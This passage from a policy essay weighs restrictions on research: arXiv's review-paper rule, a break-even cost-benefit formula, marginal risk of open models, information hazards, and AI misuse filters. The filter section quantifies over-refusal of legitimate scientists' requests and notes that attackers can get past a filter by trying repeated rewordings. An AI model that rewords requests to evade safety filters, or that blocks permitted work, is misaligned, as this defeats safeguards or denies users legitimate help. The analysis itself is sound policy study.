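Elazar and Antoniak's stronger objection is that a single rule for all of computer science affects some fields far more than others. Reviews and position papers make up 49% of the papers in Computers and Society, but only 2% in computer vision. Their share is also high in subjects such as education and health informatics. In these fields, a review or an argument is often the main form of scholarship. They write that the policy could cut Computers and Society by half, but this is an upper limit, since authors can still post a paper once a journal or conference accepts it. Elazar and Antoniak's classification also implies about 1,000 reviews a month, so it may be broader than arXiv's.

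Systematic reviews of computer science research count as reviews too, so other scientists may have to wait months to read even the accepted ones on arXiv. Some authors can post elsewhere. The Stanford Digital Repository offered to host affected papers, but only for Stanford authors. Papers scattered over many university sites are harder for people writing later reviews to find.

### Whether peer review is a good filter

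Another objection is that peer reviewers may favour papers that agree with AI. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) examines this with an economic model in which an AI summarises the papers on a scientific question by reporting the majority conclusion. Some of those papers just repeat the AI's answer. The rest are written by careful researchers, who are usually right, but if the AI is wrong, reviewers may reject their papers for contradicting it.

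In a hypothetical set of 100 papers on a question that an AI gets wrong, 25 repeat the AI's answer. The other 75 are careful, and 80% of them are right, so 60 papers are correct and 40 are wrong. A summary of all 100 gets the right answer. If reviewers reject half of the papers that disagree with the AI, only 30 correct papers remain alongside the 40 wrong ones, and the summary gets the wrong answer.

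In general, the summary is correct as long as the share of papers that repeat the AI's answer stays below 1 − 1/(q(1 + r)), where q is the chance that a careful paper is right and r is the chance that reviewers accept a dissenting one. If q is 0.8, this limit is 37.5% on an open server, which accepts every dissenting paper (r = 1), and about 17% if reviewers accept half of them. According to the paper, arXiv's rule therefore adds a harmful filter to a server that had none.

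The best reply to the objection also comes from the formula, in which an open server protects the truth only while the share of papers that repeat the AI stays low. A flood of generated reviews raises that share. A filter would help if it removed those papers and kept the dissenting ones. The model also treats each paper as one vote, whereas a systematic review weighs studies by their size and quality. arXiv's rule doesn't apply to original research, so a dissenting experiment can still appear at once. The objection is most convincing for position papers, whose purpose is often to disagree.

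The rule also moves work from arXiv to conferences and journals, which have the same problem. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, decided to reject 178 (18.4%) of the submissions to its 2026 position paper track for breaking its rules on AI. For another 123, it asked the authors to prove that they had contributed substantially. The conference relied on Pangram, so a false alarm from that detector could now also keep a paper off arXiv.

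### Submissions since the rule

Submissions to arXiv continued to grow. Contaldi (2026) analysed arXiv's monthly counts with an AI agent, which also wrote the first draft of his paper. The number of papers listed in computer science grew by 33% between January–September 2025 and the same months of 2026, compared with 24% the year before. In September 2026, arXiv received a record 40,363 submissions across all subjects.

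These figures cannot show whether the rule worked, because they do not separate reviews from other papers. Losing all of the roughly 1,000 reviews a month would have removed only about 5% of the 19,618 computer science papers from that September, and growth in other papers would have hidden the loss. Testing the rule properly would require the number of reviews submitted, rejected and later accepted, which arXiv has not published.

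Submissions have also risen outside computer science. Since December 2025 they have been 17% above their earlier trend, and in mathematics they doubled within a year. Contaldi links this to AI agents that can carry out long tasks alone, because the rise came a few months after their release and was largest in fields that need no laboratory. He cannot tell which papers used AI or whether they are any good.

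ArXiv has since added rules that apply to every field. Authors who submit unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that do not exist, risk a year's suspension, according to CERN Courier (2026). These rules are closer to Cochrane's approach, since they hold authors responsible for mistakes rather than excluding a whole type of paper. They catch only obvious carelessness, though, and Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, says detection tools quickly become outdated as AI and its users adapt.

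From 1 October 2026, arXiv also limits each person to two new papers a month. By 23 October, it had received 14% more papers than in the whole of October 2025. Contaldi had expected the limit to have little effect, at least in mathematics, where two-thirds of the growth came from more authors, most of whom wrote only one or two papers a month.

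## Weighing the costs and benefits of a restriction

Proposals for restricting research often call for weighing its harm against its benefit. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, for example, calls for criteria for withholding or delaying details of a method "when the foreseeable harm outweighs the benefits of immediate disclosure". Two editors can accept this rule and still disagree about every paper, because they have to guess both the harm and the benefit. A simple formula can show which of these guesses matter, though it cannot replace them.

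### A break-even formula

A restriction pays when

s × p × H > C

- p is the yearly chance that the open item, such as a paper, data set or model, makes a serious attack succeed.
- s is the share of that chance that the restriction removes.
- H is the harm the attack would do.
- C is the value of the research lost each year.

The left side is the harm that the restriction prevents in an average year. The restriction is worth its cost if p is above the break-even value, C / (s × H).

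Suppose a restriction costs $50 million a year in lost research and removes 30% of the risk of an attack that would do $1 trillion of damage. These numbers are invented. The restriction breaks even if the yearly probability of an attack without it, p, is $50 million ÷ (0.3 × $1 trillion), or about 1 in 6,000. If attackers can easily get around the restriction, so that it removes only 3% of the risk, the break-even p is about 1 in 600.

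The table shows how much harm the restriction prevents in an average year for different values of p. The restriction is worthwhile only where that amount is above $50 million.

| Yearly chance of an attack (p) | Harm prevented if s = 0.3 | Harm prevented if s = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $3 billion | $300 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $300 million | $30 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $30 million | $3 million |
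| 1 in 100,000 | $3 million | $300,000 |

### Which inputs anyone can measure

The answer usually depends on p, because informed people can disagree about it by a factor of a thousand, while estimates of C are unlikely to differ that much. p is also the hardest to measure. To be 95% confident from the historical record alone that p is below 1 in 6,000, someone would have to observe about 18,000 years without an attack.

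Researchers can make some progress by splitting p into the number of people who try each year and the amount by which the item raises each person's chance of success. If two people try each year, and the item raises their chances from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, then p is about 1 in 5,000, just above the break-even point in the first example. Uplift trials try to measure the increase in each person's chance, though the results of the best laboratory trial so far were consistent with both a large decrease in success and a doubling. Intelligence agencies may know something about how many people try, but they rarely publish it.

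H can also range from a single poisoning to a pandemic. Naming a specific threat narrows that range and makes it harder to justify a restriction aimed at one kind of attack by citing the damage from another.

The other two inputs, s and C, are easier to study. Testers can try to evade a restriction and check whether the same material is available elsewhere, which gives a rough value for s. Economists have estimated parts of C for older restrictions, and developers could count refusals and waiting times. It therefore makes sense to estimate C and s first, choose a specific H, calculate the break-even p, and then ask whether a p that high is defensible. This often makes a precise estimate of p unnecessary. For example, if the break-even p is 1 in 10, few people will think the restriction worthwhile.

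### Marginal risk

An attack that would have succeeded anyway does not count towards p, which is a measure of marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models:

1. name the threat and the likely attackers;
2. describe the risk that exists without open models;
3. describe the existing defences;
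4. look for evidence that open models add to the risk;
5. ask how easily new defences could respond;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" sets out steps for assessing how much risk open models add to what already exists. It applies these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and finds six of them incomplete. It also makes preliminary assessments of two threats. It judges that open models add little risk in automated searches for software flaws, because attackers have long had such tools and defenders can use the models too. But it finds a considerable added risk of fake sexual images of real people, because anyone can adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, and many such models run on a phone.

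The assessment of software flaws dates from February 2024. It would need repeating if a developer released an open-weight model with the abilities that Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

Kapoor and colleagues note that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but does not by itself show that open models increase the risk. Nor does it show that the risk is small. They also acknowledge that their steps provide no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its marginal risk and do not count the cost of withholding a model. The break-even formula includes that cost as C.

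Marginal risk can be misleading when several developers are about to do the same thing. If two companies plan to release similar models in the same week, each can truthfully claim that its release adds almost no risk. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, reject this excuse and argue that researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

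That is the right question for a government or a group of journals that can set a rule for everyone. A company acting alone should also consider whether others would follow its example, as one of the students who had copied GPT-2 followed OpenAI's. But if competitors will release the same thing anyway, holding back imposes the cost C and removes very little risk.

### How much risk a restriction removes

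The value of s depends on what makes the information dangerous. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, distinguishes data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from idea hazards, where the general idea is enough for a capable person to work out the rest. Withholding a data set can reduce a data hazard considerably, but it has little effect on an idea hazard if the abstract reveals the idea. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 revealed the idea in the same way.

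Sometimes a restriction increases the danger, which makes s negative. Bostrom uses the term "attention hazard" for drawing an attacker's attention to especially useful information, even if it is already public. Clumsy attempts at suppression can do this. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

Alternatives also reduce s. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* (Smith and Sandbrink, 2022) argues that openness helps with most biological research but increases the risk from a small subset. Smith and Sandbrink know of at least one paper that bioRxiv turned down because of public health concerns and that later appeared on arXiv. They suggest that if one preprint server flags a paper, the others could agree not to post it until experts have reviewed it. This would make the restriction more effective, but if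 one server flagged a paper by mistake, the others would also hold it back until the review.

An attacker also has to get past several barriers, so a restriction on one of them may matter little if the others are weak. According to the Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, laboratories, trained staff and DNA manufacturers are still barriers, but they are weakening. Some manufacturers do not screen orders, and people can use open-source models without any company's safeguards. The report recommends mandatory screening of all synthetic DNA orders longer than 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. If that worked, it would reduce p for many papers, data sets and models at once, and some restrictions on them would no longer do more good than harm.

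### Whether openness helps attackers or defenders more

Restrictions also affect people who would use the information to prevent attacks. Shevlane and Dafoe compare how publication helps attackers and defenders. Attackers benefit most if they have enough skill to use a discovery but not enough to make it themselves. Defenders benefit if the discovery leads to a remedy they can distribute.

Publishing a software flaw often favours defenders, because programmers can fix it within weeks and send the fix out in an automatic update. Flaws in physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only completely effective remedy was to replace the locks. Defenders benefit even less from published nuclear engineering, since the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build better shelters.

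Shevlane and Dafoe think the weaknesses exposed by AI research are often more like flaws in physical locks than flaws in software, because an update can't fix them. Much AI misuse exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research is bad for security in "a significant fraction of cases". They base this on examples and reasoning, without data on how often publication led to attacks or prevented them. Their conclusion also leaves out the benefits of publication unrelated to security, so it does not show that researchers should publish less.

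The formula can include defenders. Let d be the yearly chance that the open item stops a serious attack that would otherwise have succeeded, and t the share of that protection that the restriction removes. The restriction then pays when

(s × p − t × d) × H > C

Suppose p is 1 in 1,000 and s is 0.3, so the restriction prevents 3 attacks in 10,000 years. If d is 1 in 2,000 and the restriction removes half of this protection, it also allows 2.5 attacks in 10,000 years. With H still at $1 trillion, the net benefit is $50 million a year, which only just covers the lost research. An estimate that left out the defenders would put the benefit at $300 million a year.

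Including defenders also helps with a problem in the original formula, where a large enough H seems to justify any restriction. If an attack could do $1 quadrillion of damage, the break-even p in the first example falls to 1 in 6 million, and nobody can estimate p well enough to show that it is lower. With defenders included, H also multiplies the lost protection, so when H is enormous, C hardly matters and the restriction is worthwhile only if s × p is larger than t × d. For the worst attacks, the most important drawback of a restriction may therefore be that it delays vaccines and warning systems.

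Managed access is attractive because it could keep s high and t low. To limit the loss further, Smith and Sandbrink suggest that researchers who cannot share a data set could provide simulated data, a safer subset, or a checksum, a short digital fingerprint that lets others confirm later that the file has not changed. They also suggest reviewing risky projects when scientists register their plans, though the most worrying research is often exploratory and hard to describe in advance. They concede that access controls may hinder research without effectively preventing misuse, in which case C would be high and s low.

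### Filters for rare misuse

Malicious requests to an AI model are rare, so a filter with a low error rate can still block many more legitimate requests than malicious ones. Suppose 10 of a million requests are malicious, and the filter catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. On average, it blocks 9.5 malicious requests and about 20,000 legitimate ones, or about 2,100 legitimate requests for each malicious one.

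A filter can be worthwhile even if it wrongly stops about 2,100 requests for every malicious one it stops. If each wrongly stopped request costs a scientist $20 of time, stopping one malicious request costs about $42,000. When the possible harm is $1 trillion, the filter's expected benefit exceeds this cost if a malicious request has more than a 1 in 24 million chance of leading to an attack that the filter would prevent.

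The case for the filter is weaker if malicious users have alternatives or mistakes are expensive. If 99 in 100 malicious users would get the same help elsewhere, the filter is justified only if a malicious request has at least about a 1 in 240,000 chance of leading to the harm. If each mistake also costs $1,000, because a project stalls, that threshold rises to about 1 in 4,800. The filter is much harder to justify against smaller harms. For a poisoning whose harm is valued at $10 million, with the same alternatives available, a malicious request would need a 42% chance of leading to the poisoning even if each mistake cost only $20.

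A developer that has decided to use a filter must still choose how strict to make it. The average of 2,100 is a poor guide to that choice, because each increase in strictness tends to have greater drawbacks than the last. The table compares three invented settings, each catching more malicious requests than the one above it.

| Filter | Malicious requests stopped | Legitimate requests stopped | Extra legitimate requests stopped for each extra malicious one |
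|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly stops 0.2% | 8 | 2,000 | 250 |
| Catches 95%, wrongly stops 2% | 9.5 | 20,000 | 12,000 |
| Catches 99%, wrongly stops 10% | 9.9 | 100,000 | 200,000 |

If each mistake costs $20, the first setting costs $5,000 for each malicious request it stops. Moving to the strictest setting costs $4 million for each additional malicious request it stops. A developer might reasonably accept the first setting but reject the strictest.

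A filter's catch rate applies to each request separately, but an attacker can try again. If 20 rewordings each had an independent 5% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed about 64% of the time. A developer may therefore gain more from noticing repeated attempts by one user than from making the filter stricter for everyone.

### Why the least cautious actor decides

If several people hold the same dangerous information, any one of them can publish it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that such information will be published too often even if everyone means well. Auctions have a similar problem. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

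In the model from "The Unilateralist's Curse", each person estimates the value of publishing with some random error. Suppose publication would be harmful, with a true value of −1, and a typical error is 1. One person has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. If four people decide independently, the chance that at least one makes this mistake and publishes is about 50%. The paper gives the example of the hydrogen bomb's mechanism, which probably only four governments knew until the late 1970s. Each had kept it secret, but the staff of *The Progressive*, a magazine, worked it out and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

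Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position defer to the group, for instance by discussing the evidence, voting or following an institution's rules. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until they could agree on safety guidelines at a conference the following February. In the model above, a majority vote among five people would wrongly favour publication only about 3% of the time, but this assumes that their errors are independent. If everyone relies on the same mistaken report, a vote helps much less.

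The same problem occurs in reverse when any one party can block a project. If a beneficial study has a true value of +1 and needs approval from a funder, a university, a journal and a data committee, the chance that at least one of them wrongly refuses is again about 50%. Adding another reviewer with a veto can therefore make decisions worse. The argument supports caution in using a veto, as well as in releasing something that anyone could release.

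Bostrom and colleagues concede that deferring to the group might not have improved history, since much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay on an online forum, argues that loyalty, punishment and the loss of funding already discourage people from acting alone, so anyone who wants caution should point to a specific harm. This is a good objection to a general rule for science, but it is less convincing for a hazardous method, where the harm is specific and a scientist may win recognition for publishing first. Bostrom and colleagues' model also fits companies' decisions poorly, because it assumes that everyone is trying to serve the common good.

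### Irreversible releases and lost lives

A developer can loosen a restriction later but cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. This is a reason to delay a release, even when it looks beneficial on average.

Suppose a model would produce research worth $50 million a year for ten years. There is a 2% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case an open release would cause an average of $1 billion of harm a year. For simplicity, assume the restriction blocks all of the research and all of the harm while it lasts.

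| Decision | Research value | Expected harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | $500 million | $200 million | $300 million |
| Wait a year for a test that settles the question, then release only if safe | $441 million | $0 | $441 million |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then release | $450 million | $180 million | $270 million |

Waiting is the best choice if the developer learns whether the model is dangerous and the worst if it learns nothing. Irreversibility therefore justifies a delay only if someone uses the time to test the model or prepare a defence. The test would also have to cost less than the $141 million it gains in this example.

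Delay can also be irreversible, since ending a restriction does not help a patient who died before a treatment arrived. If a life is worth $10 million (another invented figure), a C of $50 million is equivalent to five deaths a year. A one-month delay to a treatment that would save 60 people a year would cause five deaths. Bostrom catalogues dozens of information hazards but writes that in many cases "the best response is no response", because the benefits of information may far exceed its harms.

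Lives lost because of a restriction are a reason to count C properly, but they do not by themselves justify openness, because an attack would also kill people. The argument is strongest during an outbreak and weaker for research with no clear medical use. Decision-makers may also give deaths from a restriction too little weight, because nobody can identify the patients who would have lived, whereas the victims of an attack would be widely known.

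### Who bears the cost

The formula adds up costs and benefits across society, but whoever decides usually bears only some of them. An author gets credit for a paper and suffers little of the harm if someone misuses it, which encourages too much disclosure. An AI company may face lawsuits and a damaged reputation after an attack but loses only a subscription when a scientist gives up on a project, which encourages too much restriction. Competition for customers pushes the company toward fewer restrictions. The company would choose the level of restriction that is best for society only if it bore the same share of the harm as of the lost research.

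The harm from a restriction can also fall mainly on a few people, as it did on biologists when Claude Fable 5 launched. If all 20,000 wrongly stopped requests in the filter example came from 50,000 biology requests, biologists would lose 40% of their requests, even though the overall error rate was 2%. Smith and Sandbrink warn that deciding access by an institution's track record may be unfair to scientists at other institutions. Losing a dollar of research funding may also matter more to a small laboratory with no alternative, and the total C does not reflect that difference.

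Some people gain from restrictions for reasons unrelated to safety. Bostrom observes that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy. Smith and Sandbrink point out that a researcher with fabricated data could invent a security concern to avoid sharing the data. They want someone, perhaps a peer reviewer, to verify work that the public cannot see.

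### Expiry dates, appeals and published error rates

The inputs to the formula change over time. If competitors publish similar models, s might fall from 0.3 to 0.03 within a few years, which would make the break-even p ten times as high. An expiry date would require someone to justify the restriction again with current numbers. Automatic expiry is better suited to restrictions like a filter's stricter setting, which the developer can restore the next day if it lapses by mistake. Nobody can withdraw a hazardous data set once it is public, so a fixed date for an independent review would be safer than automatic release.

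Appeals reduce C by correcting mistakes, and they tend to help the people who lose the most, because hardly anyone will appeal over a question they can easily reword. Suppose people appeal 1,000 of the 20,000 wrongly stopped requests, and each appeal costs $50 to review, for a total of $50,000. If a successful appeal saves work worth $1,000, the system pays for itself when more than one appeal in 20 succeeds. Attackers could appeal too, so reviewers might need to check identities, and some malicious requests would get through. Someone who did not impose the restriction should decide each appeal.

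Published error rates would replace some of the guesses in the formula with measurements. A useful report would give the share of legitimate requests that a filter blocks in each field, the share of malicious test requests that it misses, and how long people wait for access and for decisions on appeals.

Publishing the requests that got past the filter could help attackers, so a developer could publish the overall miss rate and show the examples only to independent testers. Those testers would also need to check the developer's figures, since a developer could make its filter look accurate by choosing easy test questions. With accurate error rates, readers could calculate how high p has to be to justify the filter, though p itself would remain uncertain.
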